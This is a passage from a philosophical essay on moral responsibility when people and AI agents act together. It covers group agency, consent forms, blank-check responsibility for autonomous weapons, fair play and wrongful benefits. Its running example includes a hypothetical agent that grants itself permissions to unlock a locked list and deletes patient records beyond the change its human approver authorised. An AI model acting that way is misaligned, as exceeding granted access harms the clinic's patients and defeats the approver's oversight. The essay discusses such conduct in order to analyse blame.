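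The theorem also assumes that everyone involved is a responsible agent. If the office replaced Omar with a second AI system, the two systems could outvote Lena on both questions, and she, the only panel member who can be blamed, could not have changed the result.

Jiang and Naumov would then look at who created that situation. In their example, two factories beside a river each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its waste, so Factory B can no longer save the fish. Factory A could not have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped its own waste. So neither is responsible on a strict test of control. But if A had held back, the fish would have depended on B alone, and B would have been responsible if they died. Factory A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang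 and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

They prove that someone is always responsible at some level if a fixed number of agents each act once, in order, and the later ones know what the earlier ones did. A third factory may require a third level, and so on. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned it to anyone. The manager who replaced Omar with a machine is in the same position as the chair.

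This result helps find the right person to question. It doesn't establish that the person is to blame, because the test covers only what each agent could have guaranteed. The manager may not have known that two AI systems would tend to agree with each other. Jiang and Naumov think identifying an individual has an advantage over group responsibility, which lets members blame one another in a circle, and in many offices it does.

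### Mixed groups

The welfare panel is a small mixed group, a group agent whose members include both people and AI systems. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, expects large mixed groups to become normal, with AI agents working as a company's engineers, inspectors and managers. He starts with a scandal that involved only people. Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known and significant risk. Many doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes, but each may deserve only a small share of the blame because of the pressure they were under and how little they understood. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state is fully culpable.

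He then argues that a mixed group might not be culpable in the same way:

1. An agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet has none.
2. A group of people grasps moral matters through its members.
3. Current AI systems have no such grasp, so a mixed group gets all of its grasp from its human members.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action.
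5. So a mixed group is culpable for an action only if people play an appropriate role in bringing it about.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A company might have a thoughtful board and a good record, but if its agents delete a clinic's records overnight with no person involved, its moral understanding is missing from the process that deleted them. The company would then be rather like the dog with respect to that deletion.

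Storrs-Fox doesn't specify in that essay which roles people have to fill. Mara's job suggests that having a person somewhere in the sequence isn't enough. If her screen showed that the change would delete patient records, the company could have applied its moral grasp through her. But if she saw only a line of code, she approved the change without anybody making a moral judgement about the records. An engineer who considered what the agent might delete before giving it permission seems a better candidate, although he made his judgement long before the clinic's request arrived.

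If a nominal supervisor can't make a company culpable, however, the company could escape blame by making all its supervisors nominal. The natural reply is to trace the company's blame to an earlier choice, as we trace a drunk driver's blame to the choice to drink. The managers who designed Mara's queue understood that clinics depend on their records, so the company could have applied its moral grasp to that design and can be culpable for it. This reply works well if somebody decided on the arrangement, but less well if agents took over one post at a time for five years and nobody considered the result as a whole.

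Storrs-Fox argues that blaming only the human members, as a group of their own, may not avoid the problem, because there may be no such group. A company's left-handed employees, for example, share no goals apart from the company's and do nothing together as left-handers. They would still not become a group agent if AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs.

His third step can be disputed from two directions. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI system might qualify as a responsible moral agent under certain conditions, much as a company can. List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to be moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. If such moral agents existed, a mixed group could rely on them to grasp moral reasons and wouldn't need people in particular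 positions. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues instead that robots can never be responsible, because an engineered product can't have the right kind of autonomy. An AI system can already write a sensible paragraph about why deleting patient records is wrong, so much of this dispute depends on whether grasping a moral reason takes more than that.

Armies already combine people and autonomous machines, and they are plausible group agents. An army has a chain of command, rules about whom its soldiers may attack, and procedures for investigating what went wrong. It can also be responsible for things that none of its officers looked at, just as a magazine's editor is responsible for the whole issue, including the articles she left alone, provided that she had a proper way of overseeing it. An army might therefore be responsible for where its surveillance drones point their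 cameras, even if no officer chose the direction. This requires oversight as real as the editor's, which the army lacks if its drones make choices faster than anyone can review them and no rule constrains those choices.

Isaac Taylor, in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that people are collectively responsible for what AI systems decide. In a short reply, Wood (2024) argued that, with almost all autonomous weapons, one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows from it. If so, there is rarely a gap in responsibility for a group to fill. But "everything" is too strong, since some consequences may be of a kind that no one could foresee. The reply also doesn't apply to Mara, who didn't deploy anything.

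### Joint responsibility without a group mind

Collective responsibility can also be understood in an individualist way, as nothing more than the joint responsibility of a group's members, even in a company. Suppose four removal workers carry a piano down a staircase, all knowing that one strap is badly frayed. The strap breaks and the piano crushes a neighbour's bicycle. On this account, each worker is responsible for the damage, jointly with the others. It would be odd to divide the fault into quarters, or to say that the team did it as a fifth agent with a mind of its own.

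Joint responsibility explains a lot with few assumptions. It also prevents members from using the group as an excuse, since a removal worker can't say that the team was to blame and he wasn't. But it depends on people doing something together, and that is not obviously true in Mara's case. The engineer who set the agent's permissions, the manager who set the pace and Mara may never have met one another. They all wanted the company's service to run smoothly, and that shared aim may be enough to make them jointly responsible for running it badly, but it is harder to say that they deleted the clinic's records together.

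The two accounts also give different results over time. Suppose the clinic discovers its loss eight years later, when everyone involved has retired. On the joint account, the blame lies with those retired people, and the company's present staff have nothing to apologise for. On List's account, the company itself owes the apology, and it still exists. The collectivist view better fits what people usually expect, though an individualist could reply that people expect the company to provide compensation, which doesn't require blame.

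Individualists also object that a company can act only if its members do something. List accepts this but denies that it makes the company's actions theirs. A person needs her muscles to wave, but she is still the one who waves. One objection to this comparison is that employees can refuse to act and muscles can't. List replies that even if a tiny agent did the work of the person's cerebellum, the wave would still be hers. He seems right about that. But if the wave started an avalanche, whether the tiny agent was also responsible would depend partly on what it knew. The company's responsibility doesn't replace that of its members, and List doesn't think it does.

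### An impossibility theorem for people and AI agents

If groups can't be responsible, each person or machine has to carry a share, and the shares should add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that this is sometimes impossible when people and AI agents work together. They set out four requirements, or axioms, for dividing up responsibility fairly:

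- **Attributability:** only those who helped to cause an outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is big enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies where people and AI agents form a feedback loop, such as when a doctor reads a system's recommendations and enters new findings, and the system then changes its recommendations. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what people would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. They argue that if every AI agent in the loop has an autonomy of at least *A*, no participant can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*.

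If the smallest loop has *k* participants, their shares can add up to at most *k*(1 − *A*). When *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, this total is less than 1, and no division of responsibility satisfies all the axioms. In one of their examples, people and AI agents trade on financial markets in loops of three, so the threshold is about 0.667. At an autonomy of 0.621, each participant can have a share of up to 0.379, and the total of 1.137 is just enough. At 0.700, each can have at most 0.300, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. Since some of the participants are machines, the people's total share is even smaller.

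The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is, at least approximately, a mixture of what a person would have chosen and a policy of its own. It further assumes that people and machines can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they help to cause it, and that the feedback settles into a single stable result. The theorem doesn't cover one-way review, however autonomous the agents are, so it doesn't apply to Mara and her agent if the agent ignores her decisions during a shift. But if the agent learns from her rejections how to word its next request, they form a loop of two, with a threshold of only 0.5.

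Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and oversight boards can't help above the threshold. Making an agent more transparent can help, but only because it lowers the agent's autonomy on their measure. They checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this confirms the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real organisations.

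The foreseeability bound is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and fires once. The stranger dies. The man could foresee this with a probability of one in six, so the bound limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. But he acted alone, and completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so his share must be 1. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case where there is no AI or feedback and one person is clearly responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a fair division always exists below their threshold, but they assume that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here the only contributor's probability is one in six. A person's share of the blame need not equal the probability she foresaw.

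More helpfully, Tibebu and Shemtaga note near the end of the paper that some traditions, such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, treat responsibility as belonging to people in their relationships with one another. They say the impossibility disappears if we require only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. But then a member can have a share of the responsibility even though nothing she did contributed to the harm, and it isn't obvious why she should.

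### How responsibility gets from the group to one approver

If Mara's company is to blame for the loss of the records, it doesn't follow that Mara is. List quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who pointed out in 1970 that if a random collection of people is responsible for something, each of them seems to be, but that this doesn't hold for an organised group. An organised group has a way of making decisions, and the fault may lie in that.

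List thinks responsibility reaches members through the roles they knowingly and voluntarily play. Managers and officials carry out the group's actions, directors and owners authorise them, and founders and policy-makers design the organisation. Mara doesn't authorise anything in List's sense, though her screen may have a button marked "authorise", because she has no say in what the company does overall. She is more like an official who carries out its policy. List doesn't offer a formula for how much responsibility comes with each role, and he denies that the members' shares have to add up to the group's.

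A role can make someone responsible even if she made no difference to the outcome. Imagine that the company's nine directors voted seven to two for the present pace of review. The motion would still have passed if any one of the seven had voted against it. But five votes were enough, and each of the seven belongs to some set of five that would have fallen short without her vote. By the test that List suggests, which lawyers also use for causes of this kind, all seven contributed. By the same test, Mara's approval helped to cause the deletion even if any other approver would have allowed it.

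All of this concerns what members themselves did. If the request looked harmless and Mara had no time to investigate it, she didn't knowingly take part in destroying anything, and her role adds little to what the individual view already implies about her. The company might be seriously to blame even though she is not to blame at all. Anyone who thinks she still shares in the company's responsibility needs a reason that doesn't depend on what she did.

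### Conscription

One possible route is conscription, in which consent, accepted benefit or practical necessity makes a person a party to a group's action, and so to its responsibility. People who consent are volunteers rather than conscripts in the ordinary sense, but the word comes closer to describing people whom the group needs and who can't easily refuse.

The three grounds parallel old theories of why citizens should obey the state:

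- **Consent:** John Locke argued that people come under a government's authority by agreeing to it. Mara agreed to do the job.
- **Accepted benefit:** H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it their fair share of the effort. Mara takes a salary from the company's work.
- **Practical necessity:** Elizabeth Anscombe argued that the state's authority comes from the need for the task it performs. The agent can't change a database until someone like Mara approves.

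Conscription makes the biggest difference for people who did nothing to cause the harm. Mara's colleague at the next desk spent the day approving changes for a chain of florists. He had no part in deleting the clinic's records, so he isn't to blame on the individual view, and on Kiener's account he doesn't even owe the clinic an answer. But he accepted the same job as Mara, draws the same salary, and does work that the service depends on. If any of these makes him a party to what the company does, he shares in its responsibility for the clinic's loss.

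That seems harsh if it means blaming him. It is easier to accept if he only has to help put things right, perhaps by working through a weekend to restore the clinic's records from old emails, or if he owes the patients an explanation. Conscription may therefore be a better theory of answerability and liability than of blame, and each ground needs to be tested against all three kinds of responsibility.

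A defender of conscription also has to explain how being bound to a group makes a person a party to what it does. The parallel with political obligation doesn't show this, because Locke, Hart and Anscombe were trying to explain why people have to do their part. Even if a citizen has a duty to pay her taxes, she isn't automatically to blame when the government spends them on an unjust war, though she may have to contribute to the reparations. Likewise, Mara's contract may oblige her to work through the queue without making the deletion partly her act.

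The explanation must also leave some members out. The company's cleaner agreed to her job, takes a salary and does work the office needs, but hardly anyone would say that she shares responsibility for the deletion of the clinic's records. The most promising difference between her and Mara is that Mara's approval was a step in the deletion, while the cleaner's work was not. If that is what matters, though, the colleague who spent his day on the florists is in the same position as the cleaner.

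## Consent as a ground for sharing in the group's responsibility

Suppose that a month before the clinic lost its records, Mara's company gave each of its approvers a form that read, "I accept full responsibility for every change I approve and for its consequences." Mara signed it. If consent can ever make someone a party to what a group does, this looks like a clear case, and the company will certainly cite the form when the clinic complains.

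Locke's theory explains at most why people who consent have to obey. Thomas Hobbes thought consent did more than that. In *Leviathan* (1651) he held that people who set up a ruler authorise everything the ruler does, so each of them is an author of those acts and can't complain about them as if they were someone else's. Applied to a company, the argument goes like this:

1. If someone authorises another to act for her, what the other does within that authority is also her act. A woman who tells her solicitor to sell her house has sold it, even if the solicitor handled everything.
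2. A person who agrees to approve actions for a company authorises what it does with her approval.
3. So those acts are partly hers, and she shares the responsibility for them.

### Authorising an act and carrying it out

The weak point is the claim that an approver authorises the company. When Mara took the job, it was the company that authorised her to approve on its behalf, as a house owner authorises a solicitor to handle a sale. If the owner has hidden a damp wall from the buyer, a solicitor who knew nothing about it doesn't share in the deceit just because she agreed to act for the owner.

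List places directors and owners among those who authorise a company's acts, and people like Mara among those who carry them out. The distinction matters because an authoriser can be responsible for acts she never saw, while someone who carries out the company's acts is responsible only for her own part in them. A director who voted to buy the agent and let it alter clients' databases helped to authorise the deletion, though he had never heard of the clinic.

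Mara does authorise the agent's individual actions, much as a magistrate authorises a search by signing a warrant. A magistrate who signs without reading is responsible for that search but not for how the police behave in general. Mara's approvals can likewise make her responsible for particular changes, but the individual view already implied that. The form is also meant to make her answer for consequences as if she had a say in how the company works, but it didn't give her that say.

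### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Mara's signature is express consent. An approver gives tacit consent if her conduct amounts to agreement, for example if she keeps working after the company posts a notice that anyone who approves changes accepts responsibility for them. Hypothetical consent is the agreement someone would have given if asked.

Locke needed tacit consent because few citizens ever expressly agree to be governed. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) describes Hanna Pitkin's objection to this. Locke says a government needs each person's consent, but he counts living in the country as consent, so the government rules people who consent and people who don't in exactly the same way. A company notice that counts logging in as consent has the same problem, since an approver who writes to her manager every week to reject the notice has consented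 as fully as a colleague who welcomes it. Silence can be consent when a chairman asks for objections and anyone could easily raise one, but it means little if the only way to object is to resign.

Hypothetical consent is weaker still. It may help to justify operating on an unconscious patient who would have agreed, but a shop can't charge a woman for a coat just because she would have bought it if she had walked past the window. Edmundson (2011) observes that both tacit and hypothetical consent have seemed untrue to the core idea of giving consent willingly. Manson, writing about organ donation, calls theories that base political authority on presumed or hypothetical consent "notoriously problematic". Showing that Mara would have agreed to the company's terms is at most evidence that the terms were fair. She probably would not have agreed if she had known how often the agent made mistakes.

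### A blank check for autonomous weapons

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, use express consent to answer Sparrow. They accept his view that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly be blamed when a fully autonomous weapon commits a war crime. But they argue that a president or general could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, even if nothing else connected her to it. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

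Champagne and Tonkens argue that people can create a connection just by agreeing to it, as English speakers did with the word "chair" and chairs. Scapegoating connects a person to a wrong in a similar way, but it is unfair because the scapegoat has no choice. They think the connection becomes fair if the person understands the risk and volunteers. Sparrow objected to other people assigning responsibility to an officer, but under the "blank check" proposal the officer assigns it to herself.

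Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, an officer would accept responsibility for autonomous weapons as a condition of holding her office, in exchange for its prestige. She would take on blame and punishment for the weapons' crimes, and also praise for any good they did. An officer who didn't trust the weapons could refuse to deploy them, and if no one was willing to accept responsibility, no one should use them. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept it, since their answers might be enough to stop the weapons' development.

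They compare the officer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' misconduct as part of the job, even when nothing she did clearly caused it. But a captain also commands those officers and can discipline them. Her responsibility may depend on that power at least as much as on her acceptance of the post, and the officer has much less of that power over the autonomous weapons.

The proposal also assumes that a commander will be punished if the weapons misbehave. Champagne and Tonkens expect this prospect to make her work hard to make sure the weapons are safe. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody involved. An officer who expected similar treatment would risk little by signing.

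### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, agrees that people can make themselves responsible by saying so, but argues that they can take on only answerability this way.

Kiener compares choosing to owe someone an explanation to making a promise. When a man promises to help a friend move house, the friend gains control over what he owes her, because only she can release him. The philosopher David Owens holds that promising exists because people have an interest in this kind of control. Kiener thinks people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. They want someone to *owe* them an explanation, not just to give them one. Being owed an explanation means their injury is more than an insurance matter, and because they can waive it, they have a say in what happens next. If nobody owes them an explanation, someone can meet this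 interest by choosing to owe them one.

Unlike the blank check, taking responsibility can happen after the harm as well as before it. Only people involved in developing or using the system can do it, because victims might be insulted if a stranger claimed responsibility. An offer means more from someone who was close to the harm or contributed something important to it. Mara's colleague who spent the day on the florists uses the same agent, so perhaps he could offer the clinic an answer, but it would mean far more from the manager who set the pace. Kiener adds that people sometimes have a duty to take responsibility, at least when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so.

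Under Kiener's later theory of strict answerability, many of the people who contributed to a harm owe an answer even if they don't volunteer. Volunteering could still be useful, because it would give the patients a particular person to question and make clear what she owes them.

| | Champagne and Tonkens | Kiener |
|---|---|---|
| What the person takes on | Blame, punishment and praise | A duty to explain, which may lead to duties to apologise and prevent a repeat |
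| When | Before the harm | Before or after the harm |
| Who can do it | A senior official who understands the risk | Anyone involved in developing or using the system |
| Can a post require it? | Yes | Yes |

People can also take on liability by signing something. A woman who guarantees her brother's rent owes the landlord money if he doesn't pay, though she has done nothing wrong. So when Mara accepted "full responsibility", she may have agreed to take the blame, to explain herself or to pay, and the form doesn't specify which.

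### Whether Mara's signature is valid

*What does "informed consent" mean?*, guidance for teams that develop AI for Britain's Ministry of Defence, borrows four conditions from medical ethics. The person must be capable of making the decision, have the relevant information, understand it, and agree voluntarily. Mara is plainly capable, but it is less certain that she meets the other three conditions.

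Before signing the consent form, the approver needs whatever information a reasonable person would want, including how often the agent proposes something harmful, how many of its requests are unreadable, and whether the company keeps backups. If a harmful change gets past her about once every eight shifts, more than 25 will get past her in a year of 220 shifts. Fewer people would probably sign if the form included that number. The company doesn't have to know every risk, since patients can consent to a new treatment as long as they know that some of its effects are unknown.

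Doctors often check that a patient has understood by asking him to repeat the information back. If Mara's manager asked her to do this with the form, Mara might say it meant she would get a warning if she was careless. If the company intended to make her pay the clinic's losses, she hasn't consented to that.

Singh adds that a person must be paying attention when she consents, and that whoever receives her consent must not mislead or dominate her. He criticises the common practice of asking users to accept software licences and tracking notices. These are complicated and non-negotiable, so people agree to whatever is on the screen. If Mara's form appeared between two training videos on her first morning, she probably gave it no more thought than she gives to a request in the queue.

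Mara's consent depends on whether she signed voluntarily. The Ministry of Defence guidance compares a mobster's threat with a manager who says "do this project or you're fired". The threat clearly invalidates consent, but the manager's ultimatum is a harder case, because the employee can still decide whether keeping the job is worth doing the project. So the risk of dismissal doesn't automatically invalidate Mara's signature, though it counts for more if she has no other job to go to. Champagne and Tonkens say that an officer who is forced to sign is not liable, and that whoever forced her would arguably be responsible for what the machines do. By that rule, a manager who bullied Mara into signing might bear the responsibility he was trying to give her.

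Champagne and Tonkens use medical consent as a model, which raises a further problem. A patient who accepts the risks of an operation gives up some complaints about harm to himself. Mara's form is about harm to the clinic's patients, who signed nothing. Those patients can still hold the company and its managers responsible, whatever she agreed to with her employer.

### What an approval covers

Valid consent covers only what the person agreed to. A patient who agrees to have his appendix removed has not agreed to have a kidney removed, even if the same surgeon could do both.

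Suppose Mara approved a request that read "Remove duplicate entries from the clinic's appointment list". The agent found the list locked, gave itself permission to unlock it, and deleted the patient records linked to it. Mara's approval covered removing the duplicates and whatever that would normally involve. It probably also covered ordinary slips, such as removing a real appointment that looked like a duplicate. It didn't cover the agent's decision to change its own permissions, or what the agent did with them. If she had reason to expect something like this, she may have been negligent, but she still didn't agree to it.

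The answer would change if the request had been broader. If Mara had approved "Tidy up the clinic's database and fix any problems you find", the agent could have deleted old records as part of the task. But the more a single approval covers, the less the approver knows about what she is agreeing to. If the company bundled Mara's 1,200 daily requests into 40 plans of 30 steps each, she would have 12 minutes for each plan, which is still 24 seconds a step. She might notice patterns she would have missed in separate requests, but she would also be answerable for any choices the plan left to the agent.

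Did she consent to requests she never understood, simply by taking the job? People can consent to a kind of risk without understanding every instance of it, as anyone does who boards a plane. An approver could accept that an obscure request will occasionally get past her even if she is careful. But she needs to know roughly how often. If she expects two unreadable requests a month and gets 60 a day, she has not agreed to the job she is doing. (She could sign without wanting to know, but only a minority of bioethicists would let even a patient waive information about his own treatment, and the risk here is to other people.)

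### Whether a signature can transfer blame

Kiener's main objection to the blank check is that blame requires fault. If an officer took every precaution and had good reason to deploy the weapon, she is not at fault, and her signature can't make blame fitting. If she is at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. He adds that we can't fittingly hate someone just because she declares herself worthy of hatred.

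Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the officer is at fault because she deployed weapons that she knew might commit crimes. But then her fault is the deployment, which would be just as wrong without the signature. They also suggest that in automated warfare it may be wise to drop the requirement that a responsible person helped to cause the wrong. That might be a reason to adopt a rule for punishing officers, but it doesn't show that the officers deserve punishment.

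Strict liability in criminal law does not help them much either. Kiener points out that strict liability offences are normally minor and carry little stigma, whereas the officer would be convicted of a war crime. Her consent makes this somewhat fairer, because she could have turned down the post. But she chooses only once, before she can know what the weapons will do. If she could instead decide case by case whether to accept responsibility, there would again be nobody to blame whenever she declined.

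A signature can affect blame less directly, by creating duties. If a babysitter agrees to watch a child beside a swimming pool and falls asleep, she is at fault, while a hotel guest who falls asleep there is not. Her agreement changed what counts as negligence on her part, without transferring anyone's blame to her. Similarly, Mara's form could oblige her to report suspicious patterns, and she would then be at fault if she noticed one and kept quiet.

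Signing the form can make her blameworthy only for neglecting duties that she can carry out. It doesn't give her ten minutes for each doubtful request, so it can't make her blameworthy for failing to spend them. If she knew when she signed that nobody could keep such a promise, she is at fault for making it, rather like the engineer who lent his name to an empty role, but that is not the same as being to blame for the deletion.

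### Cheap signatures and open-ended promises

Signing a contract can't be enough to make someone share responsibility for the clinic's loss, since the company's cleaner has signed one too. Mara's form is more specific, because it covers only the changes she approves. If the colleague who was working on the florists had signed an identical form, it would cover only the changes he approves, so it couldn't make him share responsibility for the clinic's loss.

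But if responsibility depends on who signs a form, managers can decide who is responsible by choosing who gets the form, and they can avoid signing one themselves. Champagne and Tonkens largely avoid this problem because they want the signature of someone senior enough to decide whether to use the weapons at all. The equivalent in Mara's company would be a director who could switch the agent off. If he accepted responsibility for everything it did to clients' data, he would have a reason to check that it was safe, as Mara does, and also the power to stop it if it wasn't, which she mostly lacks.

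The form also has no limit. Every change has consequences, and some may appear years later in ways nobody could have guessed. A promise normally needs some definite content, so that both sides can tell whether the person has kept it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a blank check leaves the amount open but makes it clear who signed it.

That reply works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Insurers promise to pay for accidents that haven't happened yet, but they charge for it, study the statistics and usually set a maximum. Mara did none of this, and without a maximum she could owe the clinic more than she will ever earn. An open-ended promise to answer is more reasonable, because she knows she will have to explain her part if something goes wrong, even if she doesn't know when. This is why Kiener thinks an employer may make answerability a condition of a post, although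 he rejects the same condition for blame and punishment. It is hard to see what she could do to keep a promise to be blameworthy.

### When refusing would be wrong

Many people never consent to anything of this kind, and some refuse. Edmundson calls the equivalent difficulty for theories of government the "problem of massive nonconsent". David Estlund tried to solve it with the idea of normative consent. Most people accept that consent is void if it is forced. Estlund argues that a refusal can be void too, if the person had a duty to agree, and that she is then in the same position as if she had agreed.

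On Estlund's view, a refusal to accept someone's authority has no effect if the refusal is wrong. If a deckhand filling the lifeboats of a burning ferry asks a strong passenger to follow her instructions, and he says that he doesn't take orders, he is under her authority anyway because his refusal is wrong. *Authority, Delegation, and Plans* (Adamo, 2023) develops a related theory about the state. On this theory, if a government makes adequate plans and justifies them publicly, citizens have a duty to delegate social planning to it, whether or not they want to.

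Unless Mara had a duty to sign the form, the company can't say that it would have bound her even if she had refused. The passenger has a duty to cooperate because people may drown, but nothing comparable required Mara to accept unlimited responsibility for work she couldn't check. If clients would have relied on her signature, she may even have had a duty to refuse. Adamo's theory is about governments, but the company would fail the same test, since a plan that allows 24 seconds for each change is hardly adequate.

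It is also unclear what to say about people who never had the chance to refuse. In *Normative consent and authority*, Estlund considers what he calls the opportunity objection: a failure to consent is void only if the person had an opportunity to consent. An approver who was on holiday when the company handed out the forms has not wrongly refused, so there is no refusal to void. A defender of normative consent might reply that it would be odd if she escaped a duty just because nobody asked her.

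Even when a refusal is wrong, cancelling it may not produce consent. An election official who throws out an invalid vote against a proposal doesn't add a vote in favour. And if the danger on the ferry is serious enough to give the passenger a duty to agree, it seems serious enough to give him a duty to help, whether or not we treat him as having agreed. Edmundson concludes that theories of this kind have too few of the virtues of ordinary consent to justify political obligation.

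But suppose Estlund is right that the ferry passenger has a duty to obey the deckhand. She tells him to lower a boat that she should have known was cracked, and he does. It sinks, and several people die. He had no way of knowing about the crack and no time to inspect the boat. His duty to follow her orders is a reason to blame her rather than him for the deaths.

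## Accepted benefit as a ground for sharing in the group's responsibility

Suppose Mara never signed the form, but the company pays her a bonus of five cents for every request she clears, whether she approves or rejects it. At 1,200 requests a shift, she earns an extra $60. If the clinic's patients learn about the bonus, they will probably feel that someone who made money from hurried approvals can't treat the loss as only the company's problem. The company might say that she consented to the risks by taking the money, but the patients think that people who share in an activity's gains should share in its losses, whether or not they consented to the risks.

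### The principle of fair play

H. L. A. Hart stated a version of this idea in 1955. When several people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, he argued, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from everyone who benefited from theirs. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 as a duty of fair play, which applies when:

- the scheme is just and benefits its members;
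- it works only if nearly everyone cooperates;
- cooperating costs each person something, or at least limits her freedom;
- someone who does nothing can still enjoy the benefits if the others do their part.

Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do her part. For example, an employee who drinks the office coffee every day should pay into the coffee fund.

In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) doubts that all these conditions are necessary. He imagines a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure. Even if half the residents could water their lawns without affecting the pressure, someone who secretly watered his would be treating the others unfairly. Simmons thinks fair play has some force even among criminals, though the wrongness of a scheme can be a stronger reason not to help.

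A person can acquire a duty of fair play without intending to or realising it. So Mara could refuse every form the company gave her and still owe something because she took the bonus.

### Accepting a benefit and receiving one

Robert Nozick rejected the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, a man's neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the district with it. They assign each of the 365 adults, including him, one day to play records, tell stories and read the news. The man sometimes opens his window to listen, and enjoys it. After 138 days his turn comes. Nozick thinks he has no duty to take it, since he might prefer having no broadcasts to giving up a day for them. If he did have a duty, any group could impose duties on its neighbours by giving them things they never asked for.

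Simmons replies that the man received a benefit but didn't accept it. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the victim has benefited, but nobody would say he accepted the benefit. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

Whether someone has accepted a benefit is easy to judge when the benefit is what Simmons calls "readily available", meaning people can avoid it without inconvenience. A householder who asks the police to watch her house while she is away has clearly accepted their help. Other benefits are "open", such as the safer streets that come from regular patrols, which she could avoid only by moving away. Simmons allows that people can accept open benefits, but only if they know that the benefits come from other people's cooperation and consider them worth what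 they must give in return.

He also gives an example of someone who accepts a benefit without consenting to the scheme. A neighbourhood's tap water turns yellow, and the residents vote to dig a well. Jones votes against it and announces that he will have nothing to do with it. Once the well is finished, he takes water home from it every night. Jones never agreed to pay, but he plainly owes his share.

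Mara is like Jones if she has to fill in a claim each week to get her bonus, although she does it openly. Ravi, who answers the company's phones, is more like Nozick's man. Since Mara's team began clearing requests quickly, fewer clients ring to complain about delays, and he can usually eat lunch on time. He gets no bonus and never asked for the change. To avoid the benefit, he would have to resign or perhaps encourage clients to complain more.

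### From doing one's share to paying for the harm

If Mara has a duty of fair play, she owes it to the people who cooperate with her. That duty might require her to take her turn with the difficult requests instead of leaving them to colleagues. The clinic's patients are outside the scheme, and they want something else from her.

Suppose that Jones's neighbours dug their well carelessly and cracked the wall of a nearby cottage. Jones had no part in the digging, but if the neighbours have to pay for the wall, the repair becomes one of the costs of having the well, and it seems fair for him to contribute. Fair play can therefore give a member a share of the group's liability if the group owes compensation, paying it counts as one of the scheme's burdens, and the member accepted the scheme's benefits. The same argument doesn't give Jones a share of the blame, because the neighbours can't divide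 up their carelessness as they can the repair bill.

It also seems odd to ask people to support a scheme more loyally because it gained by wronging someone. In *Fair Play and Wrongful Benefits*, Avia Pasternak argues that citizens who benefit from their state's wrongful immigration policies don't owe each other a fair share of effort in return, and should instead give up the gains to compensate the victims. If she is right, and the pace of review wronged the clients, the bonus gives Mara no reason to keep the queue moving, but she may owe the clinic compensation.

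### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

Butt, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, defends such debts with a story about two hedges. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour, away on holiday, had meant to order the same peacock at the same price but forgot to post the letter. He is delighted when he comes home and sees the hedge. Should he give the woman the £1,000?

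Butt thinks the neighbour should give up the benefit, although he reports that audiences disagree sharply. He argues that it is inconsistent to condemn a wrong but refuse to undo its effects when one could do so and be no worse off than if the wrong had never happened. For people who dislike calling this an obligation, he makes the weaker claim that the neighbour can be blameworthy for keeping the benefit.

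Goodin and Barry give another example in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*. A man of 50 clears out his father's papers and discovers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. Goodin and Barry say that the son did nothing wrong by benefiting, but that he must now give up the cash value of what he gained and should make reasonable efforts to find out who lost the place. If that person's life went much worse, the son doesn't have to make up the whole difference, because he owes no more than he gained. The father or the official would have owed full compensation, however little they made from the bribe.

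The person in each example need not have accepted the benefit when it arrived. The hedge's owner was away at the time and chooses later, when he learns where the peacock came from and decides what to do about it. So Ravi might owe the clinic something after all, once he knows why his mornings are so quiet.

But not every benefit that follows from a wrong counts. Goodin and Barry exclude benefits that are only incidental. Their example is a man who shelters in a bar after someone flies a plane into a building, and meets his future business partner there. Duus-Otterström calls the principle "source sensitive" if it applies only when the same harmful act or policy produced both the victim's loss and the beneficiary's gain. Some of Ravi's quiet comes from an agent that prepares changes quickly, which wronged nobody, and only the rest comes from unsafe reviews.

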